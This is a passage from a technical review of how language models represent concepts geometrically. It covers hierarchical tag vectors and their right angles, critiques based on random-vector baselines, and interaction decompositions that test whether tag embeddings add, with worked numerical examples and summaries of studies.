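This method needs pairs of words such as *king* and *queen*. Many tags have no such pairs. For example, no word differs from *dog* only in not being a mammal. A direction also has no length, so the sum of two directions is not well defined. Park and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems with a stricter definition. A vector t(animal) represents the tag if adding it to any final embedding makes animal words more likely without changing the odds between one animal word and another or changing any causally separable concept.

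By the softmax formula, adding a vector t changes the log-odds between two words y and y′ by ⟨t, g(y) − g(y′)⟩. If *dog* had a larger inner product with t(animal) than *lizard*, adding t(animal) would favour dogs over lizards, which a vector for "animal" alone should not do. All animal words must therefore have the same inner product with t(animal). All other words must share a second, lower value, which can be set to zero by moving the origin. The vector then has a natural length, at which every animal word projects exactly onto its tip.

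For example, take four words in a made-up three-dimensional model where t(animal) = (2, 0, 0), t(mammal) = (2, 3, 0) and t(reptile) = (2, 0, 3).

| Word | g(y) | Score gained from adding t(animal) | Score gained from adding t(mammal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 3, −4/3) | 4 | 13 |
| lizard | (2, −4/3, 3) | 4 | 0 |
| sparrow | (2, −4/3, −4/3) | 4 | 0 |
| rose | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Adding the animal vector makes each of the three animals e⁴ (about 55) times more likely relative to the rose, without changing the odds among the animals. Adding the mammal vector makes only the dog more likely.

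The step from animal to mammal, t(mammal) − t(animal) = (0, 3, 0), is perpendicular to t(animal). Park and colleagues proved that this is always true when exact tag vectors exist. The step represents the contrast between mammals and other animals. If t(animal) had a component along it, pushing an embedding towards "animal" would also change the odds of a mammal against another animal. By definition, it must leave those odds unchanged. For the same reason, t(animal) is perpendicular to t(mammal) − t(reptile) = (0, 3, −3).

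The mammal and reptile vectors themselves have a positive cosine, 4/13 or about 0.31, because both contain the animal vector. The theory therefore predicts that sibling tags resemble each other and that the refinements below a parent are perpendicular to it.

The tag set {mammal, bird, reptile, fish} corresponds to a polytope, a solid whose corners are among the four tags' vectors. For a set of k values, the polytope is a simplex if the vectors' endpoints don't fit into fewer than k − 1 dimensions, so three values form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron. Park and colleagues proved that the polytope is a simplex if the model can produce every possible set of probabilities over the values, given a suitable embedding for each. If three values lay on one line, moving an embedding along it could not make the third more likely without changing the odds between the first two, whereas a triangle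 allows such a movement. The sides of the simplex need not be equal.

### The WordNet tests

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B, which has about 256,000 tokens and 2,048-dimensional vectors. They collected all the words that fall under each of WordNet's synsets, which are groups of synonyms, and added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept the 593 noun and 364 verb synsets with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They then estimated each tag's direction with a variant of LDA that favours directions on which the tag's words have nearly equal projections.

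First they fitted each vector on 70% of a synset's words and projected the other 30% onto it. On a scale where the tag's words should score 1 and all other words 0, the held-out words scored close to 1 for most synsets, and random words scored close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, the held-out words also scored close to 0. This is decent evidence that the tag vectors generalise to new words, but the scores may somewhat overstate how well they do, because a held-out word such as *dogs* can have *dog* or *Dog* in the training set.

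They next computed the change in log-odds over all pairs of words to check whether a step between two parent tags affects the child tags.

| Contrast added | Effect on that contrast | Child contrast | Effect on the child contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal → reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid → solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal → food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist → contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete → player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

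The averages fit the prediction well, but the standard deviations (after the ± signs) are large. A deviation of 1.22 in log-odds means that pushing towards "animal" often changes the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile by a factor of three, in one direction or the other. The researchers also derived the vectors for this test from all the words, including those on which they then measured the effect.

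Finally, they measured the cosine between each parent's vector and the step from parent to child. It was close to zero throughout the noun hierarchy, and also for verbs. The results for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B were largely the same. When they centred Gemma's vectors but skipped the whitening, the cosines were no longer close to zero.

### Nonsense categories and the effect of chance

A first version of these results came out in 2024 with fewer controls, and critics soon ran the same code on other word lists. In a list of emotion words, joy and sadness appeared perpendicular, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Five nonsense categories, each with around a hundred unrelated words, formed simplices and right angles just as the animal categories did. The animal categories still formed them when the critics replaced Gemma's trained unembedding vectors with random ones.

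The critics explained the right angles as normal for a space with thousands of dimensions. The cosine of two independent random vectors in d dimensions has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. In three dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.58, and random vectors form all sorts of angles. In 2,048 dimensions, it is about 0.022, so about 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.043 and 0.043, which looks like a right angle on a plot. Whitening adds to the effect because it leaves no dominant direction for many words to share.

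This is a strong argument, but it doesn't apply equally to all of the theory's predictions. Some compare two quantities that include the same vector, so the angle expected by chance is quite different from a right angle. The last column below gives the approximate cosine expected if all the tag vectors were independent, random and equally long.

| Vectors that should be perpendicular | Example | Cosine by chance |
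|---|---|---|
| Parent, and the step to its child | animal; mammal − animal | −0.71 |
| Parent, and a difference between its children | animal; mammal − reptile | 0 |
| Difference between parents, and between children | animal − plant; mammal − reptile | 0 |
| Two successive steps down the hierarchy | animal − organism; mammal − animal | −0.50 |

A right angle is very weak evidence in the second or third row, but in the first and fourth rows it needs another explanation.

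Nonsense categories can also produce a right angle between the parent and the step from parent to child, because the child's words are among the parent's words. Suppose a child consists of *dog*, *sandwich* and *running*, and its parent adds *France*, *scientist* and *diamond*. Suppose the six word vectors are perpendicular and have length one, which is roughly true of random vectors. The parent's average has a squared length of 1/6. Its inner product with the child's average is also 1/6, because the two share three words. The step from parent to child then has an inner product of 1/6 − 1/6 = 0 with the parent. Under these assumptions, the same result holds for any list of words and any part of it, whether or not the words are related.

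### How the controls changed the picture

Park and colleagues agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines and added several. They first replaced each parent with a randomly chosen tag. The cosines moved far from zero, as expected from the table, so high dimension alone doesn't explain the right angle between a parent and the step to its child.

They then shuffled the unembedding vectors, which amounts to testing nonsense categories with the same overlaps as the real ones, and the right angles remained. To remove the effect of the overlaps, they estimated every vector from its own random 70% of the words, so that the child's sample was no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosines for the shuffled vectors fell to about −0.2, while those for the real vectors stayed close to zero. Repeating the six-word calculation with 70% samples gives about −0.24 for a child with half of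 its parent's words, so the shuffled result is about what overlap would produce. The shuffled result is also nine standard deviations from zero, which makes it easy to distinguish from a right angle.

They also objected to the plot of joy and sadness, which contained no estimated vector for joy. When they estimated one from the critics' own word lists, its cosine with sadness was 0.22. The theory predicts this for two children of the same parent, emotion, though one would not expect it of opposites. This geometry may not be useful to someone who wants to make a model's output less sad, because they can't assume that reversing the sadness vector leads to joy.

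The controls add little support for the claim about simplices. Three random points almost never lie on one line, nor four in one plane, so any handful of tags will form a simplex in 2,048 dimensions. Even equal sides would be weak evidence, because random vectors of equal length are nearly perpendicular in that many dimensions and therefore nearly the same distance apart. The theorem is more informative than the plots because it concerns which probabilities the model can produce, but the WordNet tests don't check that condition.

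In Gemma, the arrangement departs from a regular shape because tags that are close together in WordNet have similar vectors. Siblings such as mammal and bird have clearly positive cosines. After shuffling, parents and children still resemble each other because their word lists overlap, but siblings become nearly perpendicular. Overlapping lists therefore can't explain the similarity of siblings, so I would put more weight on this result than on any simplex.

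The split-data test supports a weaker claim than the theory's right angle between a parent and the step to its child. It supports the claim that animal words share a component which unrelated words lack, and that mammals have about as much of it as other animals do. It doesn't show that the model divides animals up as WordNet does, because children made by splitting the real animal words into two arbitrary halves would pass too. Each half would have roughly the same average as all the animals, plus a small random difference roughly perpendicular to it. Plurals and capitalised forms weaken the test further, because the child's and parent's samples may still overlap through near-duplicates such as *dog* and *Dogs*. Shuffling destroys that resemblance, which makes the shuffled baseline easier to beat.

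Word co-occurrence offers a simpler explanation for such geometry than the one Park and colleagues give. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other in text more often. In the exponential curve they fitted to an organism taxonomy, their measure of co-occurrence falls to about 29% of its value with each step along the hierarchy. The inner products of word2vec vectors approximately match these co-occurrence statistics. The word *animal* is one step from both *bird* and *fish*, so in an idealised version it has the same inner product with each, and its inner product with the difference *bird* − *fish* is zero without the model having to keep the two levels apart.

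Nava and Wyart's theory also predicts the order of the directions by variance. After one that mainly reflects depth in the tree, the direction with the most variance should separate the broadest branches, such as plants and animals, and later ones should separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this order in word2vec vectors and in Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors. I find this account more convincing because it predicts which distinctions should be large, which the right angles alone do not. It also suggests that a hierarchy in the vectors is not evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies.

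### Hierarchies in the middle of the network

The causal inner product works only for the last layer, because it comes from the unembedding vectors, and the WordNet tests cover only single-token words. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, 2026) studied earlier layers and names longer than one token in four models from the Llama and Qwen families, using hierarchies of locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics.

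For a text such as "Tokyo is part of", the researchers took the embedding at the last token of *Tokyo* in one layer and approximated how it determines the embedding of *Japan* in a later layer. They averaged these approximations over many examples to get one linear map for each domain and level, then inverted each map to get a direction for each parent in the earlier layer. They tested the maps on branches not used to fit them, for example on Asia and Africa after fitting on the other continents, and used only facts that the model already completed correctly.

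On Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the correct parent in 75% of cases on average. A linear classifier reached 55%, even though its training set included some of the test data, and the average embedding of each parent's children reached 40%. When the researchers shuffled the parent labels within each level, accuracy fell below 2% in all four models, so the method picks up which child belongs to which parent, not just how general a concept is.

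The directions are largely specific to a domain. A map from one domain often identified parents in another, but adding its directions to embeddings there rarely changed the model's answers. Within the same domain, adding the directions made the new parent more likely than the old one in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same length. Performance was best with about 150 to 250 dimensions, a range the researchers found using the test data. That is a small fraction of the model's 4,096 dimensions, but far more than the four needed for a simplex of five continents.

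Although the subspaces differ, Sakata and colleagues report that their contents have a similar shape. They placed a growing ball around each concept vector and recorded the sizes at which clusters merged and loops appeared or disappeared. The average distance between these records was 1.88 for pairs of hierarchical domains and 4.87 when a hierarchical domain was paired with a baseline, such as random vectors or ordinary text. The comparison ignores the labels, so two clouds of points can match even if parents and children occupy different places in them. The result therefore doesn't show that the right angles found in the last layer also exist in the middle layers.

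A more direct test of hierarchy changed only the lowest link. When the researchers pushed the city of Tiberias from Israel towards Morocco, the model also preferred Northern Africa over Western Asia and Africa over Asia. For locations in Llama 3.1 8B, edits that should have changed all three levels succeeded for 30% of countries, 56% of regions and 63% of continents. Where a region or continent should have stayed the same, it did in 85% of cases. The levels clearly move together to some extent. But the continent changed about twice as often as the country, so the higher levels can't be changing only because the country changed correctly. Results for other models and domains varied a lot.

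### Categories as overlapping regions

A tree can't place "dog" under both "mammal" and "pet", because it gives each tag only one parent. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) instead describes categories by attributes, such as "can fly" or "lays eggs". Each attribute has a direction d and a threshold τ, and an embedding v has the attribute if ⟨v, d⟩ ≥ τ. The attribute therefore covers everything on one side of a flat boundary. A category with several attributes is the region where their sides overlap, so adding "can hunt" to the attributes of a bird gives a smaller region inside the bird region.

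Xiong tested this on five WordNet domains with attribute labels from GPT-4o. For animals, Gemma-7B reached an F1 score of 83.2%, compared with 45.3% for random directions. The F1 score combines the share of predicted attributes that are correct with the share of correct attributes that are found. Xiong also predicted whether one concept was a kind of another by comparing their attribute profiles, with an F1 score of up to 77.1%, versus 66.7% for a baseline that used averages. Scores were lower for abstract domains such as events.

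Any table of objects and yes-or-no attributes produces a lattice (an ordering in which any two categories have a closest common generalisation and a closest common specialisation), so the existence of one is not a discovery about language models. The evidence about the models is that attributes are readable and their profiles partly match WordNet's hierarchy. Combining categories also reflects similarity more than logical intersection. No bird is both a sparrow and a robin, so the combination of *sparrow* and *robin* should be empty, but the top results were *sparrow*, *robin*, *songbird* and *warbler*.

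### Scales and moral categories

Right angles between tags can be the wrong goal when the tags are related in meaning. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, studied 28 scales between opposites, such as kind–cruel and soft–hard. For each scale, they took the difference between the two words' input embeddings in each of ten antonym pairs and averaged the results. They compared the positions of 301 words on these scales with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people.

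People who rate a thing as soft also tend to rate it as kind, and psychologists have long known that about three dimensions summarise such ratings well. In three Gemma 3 models, three dimensions accounted for 40% to 55% of the variance across the 28 scales. If the scales were unrelated, three dimensions would account for about 11%, or somewhat more because the method picks the largest chance correlations. The scales therefore share a lot of structure, although around half of the variance lies outside the three dimensions.

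Many pairs of scales had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, well above chance in spaces with more than 1,000 dimensions. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the cosines correlated at 0.76 with the relations between scales in the survey. Soft and kind can vary independently, so a causal inner product would have to put them at right angles. Kozlowski and colleagues found that whitening lowered the average match between word positions and human ratings by about 20%. When they moved words along one scale, the model's judgements on the other scales shifted in proportion to the cosine between the scales, by up to about ten percentage points for the most closely aligned scales in the smallest model. Whitening may help isolate one property, but it removes some of the information about how properties are related.

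The choice of comparison sentences can create a direction that probes for different concepts share. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained one linear probe for each of six areas of morality, such as care, fairness and loyalty, to distinguish moral sentences from neutral sentences on the same topic. In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, the six probe directions had an average cosine of 0.26. Probes for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and sentiment, had an average of only 0.013 when trained on the same kind of matched sentences, but 0.53 when they all used one common pool of neutral sentences.

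The last number is close to what geometry alone predicts. If the concept averages and the neutral pool's average are all perpendicular to each other and equally long, the differences between any two concepts and the pool have a cosine of 0.5, because the same neutral average is subtracted from both. The moral categories seem to share something beyond this, since each had different neutral sentences. They could share emotional charge rather than morality, because the non-moral concepts don't fully control for emotional charge.

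The paper also found that the six directions fill five dimensions at every layer. Six vectors can't fill more than five once their average is subtracted, and random vectors fill five as well, so this shows only that the directions don't lie in a smaller space. A psychological theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. The directions showed no sign of these groups, and the predicted division never ranked above fourth among the ten possible ones. But with only ten divisions, the lowest p-value the test could have produced was 0.10, so it could easily have missed a weak grouping.

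## Measuring whether tags add

Testing additivity requires embeddings for combinations of tags, preferably for every combination. A regular arrangement within one tag set, such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish}, doesn't show how tags from different sets combine. For example, a model could separate formal from informal texts along one line and positive from negative texts along another, but give formal positive texts a vector that isn't the sum of the two effects.

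### The interaction decomposition

Take two tag sets, such as formality and sentiment, and let u(i, j) be the average embedding of texts with value i in the first set and value j in the second. The interaction decomposition, an old statistical tool that Trager and colleagues applied to neural embeddings in 2024, splits this vector into four terms:

u(i, j) = μ + a(i) + b(j) + r(i, j).

The first three terms are averages, and the last is a remainder.

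- The mean μ is the average over all combinations.
- The single-tag component a(i) is the average over all combinations with value i, minus μ.
- The single-tag component b(j) is the average over all combinations with value j, minus μ.
- The interaction component r(i, j) is whatever remains.

Tags add exactly when every interaction component is zero. Three tag sets have an interaction component for each pair of sets and one for all three together, and the same kind of averaging and subtracting gives each component.

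Suppose a model has two-dimensional embeddings and gives four kinds of text the vectors in the second column.

| Text | Embedding | Additive model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| formal, positive | (4, 4) | (4, 3.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| formal, negative | (4, 0) | (4, 0.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| informal, positive | (0, 4) | (0, 4.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| informal, negative | (0, 2) | (0, 1.5) | (0, 0.5) |

The mean is (2, 2.5). The formal texts average (4, 2), so the component for "formal" is (2, −0.5), and the component for "informal" is (−2, 0.5). The components for "positive" and "negative" are (0, 1.5) and (0, −1.5). Adding the mean and the two relevant components gives the third column, which differs from each embedding by 0.5.

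The squared distances of the four embeddings from their mean sum to 27. Formality accounts for 17 of this, sentiment for 9 and their interaction for 1, so the additive model explains 26/27 of the variance, or about 96%.

In the grid of *king*, *queen*, *man* and *woman*, the interaction component of *woman* is

r(woman) = ¼ [u(woman) − u(man) − u(queen) + u(king)],

which is zero exactly when the four words form a parallelogram. In the example above, the step from negative to positive is (0, 4) for formal texts and (0, 2) for informal ones. The two steps are parallel, but one is twice as long as the other, so the four points form a trapezium.

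*Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) proves that the averages have two useful properties. First, they make the single-tag vectors unique. Without a further condition, one could add any vector to both formality components and subtract it from both sentiment components without changing any sum. Requiring each set's components to sum to zero prevents this. Second, no other additive model has a smaller total squared error, whichever inner product one uses to measure it.

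The additive share of variance depends on the inner product, while exact additivity does not. If we multiply the first coordinate in the example by ten, the formality component grows but the interaction stays the same, so the additive share rises from 96% to 99.9%.

Every combination should also have equal weight. If nine out of ten formal texts in a corpus are positive, their average is (4, 3.6) instead of (4, 2), and the vector for "formal" contains a good deal of positive sentiment. Averaging within each combination first, and then across combinations, avoids this.

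### Predicting a combination from the others

If tags add exactly, three corners of the grid determine the fourth. The vector for informal negative texts should equal formal negative plus informal positive minus formal positive, which is (4, 0) + (0, 4) − (4, 4) = (0, 0). The actual vector is (0, 2), so the error is 2. That is as large as the step from negative to positive among informal texts, even though the additive model explains 96% of the variance.

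The fit looks better than the prediction because the informal negative texts contributed to the averages and pulled the model towards themselves. For a full grid with n₁ and n₂ values, a standard result on least-squares fits gives the size of this effect. The error on a combination left out of the fit equals the length of its interaction component multiplied by

n₁n₂ / [(n₁ − 1)(n₂ − 1)].

The factor is 4 on a 2×2 grid but only 1.23 on a 10×10 grid, where each average depends much less on any one combination. Held-out prediction is always the stricter test, especially on the small grids that researchers often plot.

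### How additive random vectors look

An additive model explains part of the variance even when the embeddings have no structure. Consider one coordinate of the embeddings on a grid with n₁ × n₂ combinations. Once we subtract the mean, n₁n₂ − 1 numbers can vary freely. The components of the first tag set must sum to zero, so they account for n₁ − 1 of these, and the second set accounts for n₂ − 1. The remaining (n₁ − 1)(n₂ − 1) belong to the interaction. If the embeddings are independent random vectors with the same spread, each free number carries the same variance on average. The dimension of the embeddings cancels out, and for any number of tag sets the expected additive share is

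Σ(nᵢ − 1) / (∏nᵢ − 1).

| Grid | Additive share by chance | Held-out error relative to interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 2/3 = 67% | 4.00 |
| 2 × 2 × 2 | 3/7 = 43% | 2.00 |
| 4 × 3 | 5/11 = 45% | 2.00 |
| 7 × 7 | 12/48 = 25% | 1.36 |
| 10 × 10 | 18/99 = 18% | 1.23 |

An additive share of 70% would therefore be almost no evidence of additive structure on a 2×2 grid but strong evidence on a 10×10 grid. The 2023 paper by Trager and colleagues also notes that additive vectors span at most 1 + Σ(nᵢ − 1) dimensions, where nᵢ is the number of values on the grid's i-th axis. For the 100 combinations of a 10×10 grid, that limit is 19. A hundred unrelated vectors would usually span 100 dimensions if the space had that many, so exact additivity on a large grid is very unlikely to occur by chance.

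A permutation test gives a null baseline without any assumption about how the vectors vary. It shuffles which embedding goes with which combination of labels. As long as the vectors aren't all identical, the average share over all possible shuffles is exactly the value in the formula. In the formality example, the 24 ways to assign the four vectors to the four corners give only three different shares: 26/27, 18/27 and 10/27. Their average is 2/3. The real assignment has the highest share, but so does a third of all assignments, so a permutation test on a single 2×2 grid can never produce a p-value below 1/3.

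Random vectors score worse on held-out prediction than on in-sample fit. The additive model fits random corners of a 2×2 grid well only because those corners were used to fit it. When one corner is held out, predicting it by completing the parallelogram gives three times the expected squared error of guessing the average of the other three.

### Adjectives and nouns

Trager and colleagues tried the decomposition on short phrases using ST5-XL, a sentence encoder that turns a whole text into one vector. They embedded the adjectives *big*, *small*, *new* and *old*, the nouns *bike*, *car* and *boat*, and all the combinations, and plotted the results in three dimensions to illustrate the additive structure. The plot is only suggestive, because an additive 4×3 grid can need five dimensions after subtracting the mean, and a plot of the three directions with the most variance can leave out much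 of the interaction, meaning the part that isn't additive.

They then computed the length of the interaction component for each pair in a 7×7 grid of attributes and objects. The largest values belonged to pairs whose words have a strong meaning in combination. This is consistent with their theory, in which the interaction at the last layer vanishes when the tags affect the model's predictions independently, in a sense the theory defines. The result shows where additivity fails most, but not how large the interaction is relative to the single-tag components.

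The earlier paper by Trager and colleagues gives a good example of what an interaction can contain. They used an image generator whose text encoder turns a prompt into vectors. When they used the usual vectors for "a photo of a green house", the word *house* influenced what *green* meant. They then computed single-tag vectors from a grid of five colours and four objects, and generated images from the sum of the mean, the "green" vector and the "house" vector. In these images, *green* meant just the colour, because that is what it means with most objects.

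The same paper tested additive vectors on image classification with CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions in the same space. The normal method compares each image with one caption for every pair of an attribute and an object, which requires 28,175 caption vectors for the MIT-States dataset. Replacing these with sums of only 360 single-tag vectors, computed by averaging, raised accuracy on pairs from 7.7% to 11.5%. On a dataset of shoes, the same change lowered accuracy from 12.4% to 10.8%. The averaged vectors still did better on both datasets than embeddings of captions that mention just the attribute or just the object, which reached 10.0% on MIT-States and 8.4% on the shoes.

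This is decent evidence that the sums are useful, but weaker evidence about the size of the interaction. A classifier is correct whenever the right caption scores highest, even if the captions' vectors have large errors.

### Leaving out one combination at a time

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, tested held-out prediction on ordinary sentences, for which a full grid is rarely available. They used 2,458 sentences from dialogues with a digital assistant, each labelled with the kinds of information it contains. For example, a request for an adventure film at a particular cinema in Newark has the labels "location", "theatre name" and "genre". The sentences had 47 labels between them, in 90 combinations of three or four.

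Their method has four steps.

1. Average the embeddings of all sentences with the same combination of labels, and stack the 90 averages as the rows of a matrix U.
2. Build a matrix A with one row per combination and one column per label, with a 1 where the combination includes the label and a 0 elsewhere.
3. Leave out one combination, and solve AX = U by least squares on the rest. Each row of X is then the estimated vector of one label.
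4. Add up the vectors of the labels in the omitted combination, and compare the sum with its actual embedding.

They repeated this for every combination, then ran the whole procedure 100 times with the rows of A shuffled. The table shows the average cosine between predicted and actual embeddings, and how often the actual embedding was among the five closest to the prediction. Random guessing would score 5/90, or 5.6%, on the second measure.

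| Embedding | Cosine | Cosine, shuffled | In top five | In top five, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT (sentence encoder) | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4.1% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4.0% |
| Llama-2-7b | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 4.7% |

All the differences from the shuffled results were significant at p < 0.01. Sums of label vectors carry over to combinations left out of the fit, but they are far from exact. For over 40% of the combinations, the right embedding was not among the five closest.

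Comparing the models by cosine alone would be misleading. Llama's cosine is 0.94 and SBERT's is 0.78, but predictions from shuffled labels reach 0.82 for Llama. Sentence embeddings from the same model often share a large common component, which makes any two of them look similar. A fairer measure divides the improvement over the shuffled cosine by the largest improvement possible. This gives 0.65 for Llama and 0.56 for SBERT, but SBERT is ahead on the top-five measure, so the results don't support a firm ranking of the models.

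A prediction can be bad even if the tags don't interact, because the labels leave out information. Guo and colleagues point out that the name of a cinema may reveal its location even when the sentence doesn't state it. The labels also record only that a sentence names a genre, not which one. Two combinations of tags may therefore differ because one contains more horror films, which no vector for "genre" can capture.

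The same study tested word2vec vectors for 278 words with several suffixes, such as *weightily*, which it treated as the sum of *weight*, *-y* and *-ly*. The average cosine between the predicted and actual vectors was 0.44. The squared error was only 9% below that of the best shuffled version, so the additive structure was real but weak. The method worked much better on a film recommendation model, where the researchers averaged user vectors by gender and age group. Across the 14 groups, the cosine was 0.97, and the prediction was closest to the correct group 94% of the time. The groups contain about 430 users on average, and averaging over so many removes most individual differences, which makes the group vectors much easier to predict.

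### Layers and training

Guo and colleagues ran the test on the input and on each of SBERT's six layers. The top-five score rose from 59% at the input to 66% at layer 4, then fell to 59% at the last layer. The normalised cosine rose from 0.49 at the input to 0.66 at layer 5, then fell to 0.56 at the last layer. They conclude that additivity grows through the layers before declining at the end.

The 59% at the input may be the more striking number. The researchers averaged the token vectors in each sentence to get one vector, and at the input these token vectors haven't yet mixed with each other. Their average is additive in the words by construction, so sentences that share typical words for a location or a genre will share part of their embedding. Later layers preserve this additivity and perhaps improve it a little, but the seven-point gain is about six of the 90 combinations.

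For training, they used saved versions of BERT and took the embedding at the marker token at the start of each sentence.

| Training steps | Cosine | Cosine, shuffled | Normalised cosine | In top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.02 | 44% |
| 20,000 | 0.879 | 0.772 | 0.47 | 55% |
| 40,000 | 0.877 | 0.772 | 0.46 | 48% |
| 100,000 | 0.920 | 0.832 | 0.52 | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.955 | 0.915 | 0.47 | 44% |
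| 2,000,000 | 0.954 | 0.909 | 0.49 | 48% |

The retrieval scores provide little evidence that training made the embeddings more additive, although Guo and colleagues interpret the cosines as evidence that additivity emerges during training. The untrained model puts the right embedding in the top five for 44% of combinations, as often as the model after a million steps and ten times as often as the shuffled baseline. All the untrained model's embeddings are almost identical, which explains the high cosines, but the small differences between them are partly additive. Trager and colleagues likewise observed that transformers with random weights give roughly additive vectors when each tag has its own token.

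### When the same word is a noun and a verb

Sentences with the same label often share words, so these sentence experiments can't easily show whether the additivity comes from the model or from the wording. Words with two grammatical uses make a cleaner test, because the token is the same in both. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 78 word forms that occur as both nouns and verbs, such as *walk*, and 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. The study embedded natural English sentences with six language models, three sizes from each of two families, and decomposed the average embedding of each word in each class.

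The researchers had only about 15 to 19 uses of a typical word in each class, so the averages contained noise from the particular sentences. Noise behaves like the random vectors discussed above, and some of it ends up in the interaction. To correct for this, they split the sentences for each combination into two halves and ran the decomposition on each half. They then used the inner product of a component's two estimates to estimate its squared length. A real component appears in both halves and contributes its squared length, while independent noise averages to zero. They repeated this with 200 random splits.

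The correction matters because more than half of the variance between individual uses of words came from the context. A rough calculation from the paper's figures suggests that, without the correction, noise would have added about two percentage points to an interaction that makes up only 2% to 8% of the total variance.

The table gives each component's share of the variance between the word-by-class averages in the deepest layer, as a range over the six models.

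| Tag set | Word | Class | Interaction | Interaction by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| noun or verb | 66–85% | 4–8% | 10–24% | 50% |
| subject or object | 83–90% | 5–10% | 5–9% | 49% |

The additive share was well above chance in both cases. The interaction was below 1% at the input, as expected, because the model looks up the same vector for *walk* whether it is a noun or a verb. The interaction grew in later layers as the models incorporated context.

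However, the additive share is high mainly because different words have very different vectors. Someone who wants to turn nouns into verbs needs to know how similar the step from noun to verb is for different words. The class component gives the part of this step that all the words share, and the interaction gives the part specific to each word. For nouns and verbs, the interaction was larger than the class component in every model, and the shared part makes up less than 45% of the average squared length of the step. For subjects and objects, it makes up between 35% and 69%. A tag vector can therefore fit most individual words rather poorly even when the additive share is 80% or 90%.

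The word-specific part also carries information about class. Houghton and colleagues removed the shared class direction and trained a separate probe for each word to tell its two uses apart. In the largest model of each family, the probes reached 90% and 94% accuracy for nouns and verbs, and 80% and 84% for subjects and objects, compared with about 50% when the labels were shuffled. In a control analysis, the different contexts in which the classes occur accounted for only a small fraction of the interaction. This also bears on confinement, because one direction for "verb" doesn't hold all the information about whether a particular word is a verb.

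The interaction also partly shares directions with the word and class components. Those two components were nearly perpendicular to each other, but 11% to 24% of the interaction for nouns and verbs lay in the subspace they span. The upper end of the chance range was 2% to 6%, depending on the model. Projecting an embedding onto the word and class directions therefore keeps part of the interaction.

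Some interaction is expected in any non-linear network. The researchers also trained small networks on artificial languages in which they could set the true interaction to zero. Even when it was zero, networks with a non-linear layer developed an interaction. Its median share was only 0.6% in the widest networks, but it was statistically distinguishable from zero in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Fully linear networks can't produce an interaction. A statistically significant interaction is therefore weak evidence that the data contain one, and its size is far more informative.

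### Variance that no tag can explain

Other studies report much lower additive shares, partly because they divide by a different total. In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) studied a system that generates restaurant reviews with four chosen tags: sentiment, the author's gender, cuisine and tense. An encoder averages a frozen language model's embeddings of a review and passes the result through four small networks, one per tag. Each network outputs 32 numbers, and the generator receives all 128 as a "concept code". They fitted an additive model to these codes, with one vector for each tag value.

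The model explained 31.7% of the variance with GPT-2 (124 million parameters), 38.3% with GPT-2 Medium (355 million) and 47.6% with LLaMA-3.2 (1 billion). These are shares of the variance between individual reviews, and two negative reviews of Mexican restaurants can differ in many ways that none of the four tags describes. Even a model with a separate vector for each of the 40 combinations of tags could not explain those differences, so the unexplained variance, more than half in every case, doesn't measure how much of the code is non-additive.

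The paper also reports the typical spread of codes within a combination and the spread between the averages of different combinations. If the second spread is s times the first, the combinations can account for roughly s²/(1 + s²) of the variance.

| Language model | Additive model explains | Ratio s | Rough ceiling for any model based on the tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 31.7% | 0.68 | 32% |
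| GPT-2 Medium | 38.3% | 0.76 | 37% |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 47.6% | 1.02 | 51% |

The ceilings are approximate, because the paper averages the spreads over dimensions before taking the ratio. One ceiling is slightly below the share that the additive model explains, so it must be too low. Even so, the additive model seems to capture most of what the tags could explain. The rise from 31.7% to 47.6% probably means that the codes of different combinations are easier to tell apart. It doesn't show that codes from larger models are more additive, since the ceiling rises as well. The third model also belongs to a different family, so size may not be the cause.

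Bing and Shao likewise attribute most of the remainder to variation between individual reviews. One of their arguments is that the remainder cannot come from interaction between the tags, because the tags are statistically independent in the dataset. The benchmark samples all tag combinations equally, so this independence holds for all six pairs of tag sets.

Tags can interact in the embeddings even when their labels are independent. In the formality example, the four combinations also occur equally often, so formality gives no information about sentiment, yet the embeddings have an interaction of length 0.5. The interaction component depends on where the model puts each combination of tags, which isn't determined by how often the tags occur together. The balanced dataset does prevent the vector for one tag from containing part of another merely because the two tags often co-occur.

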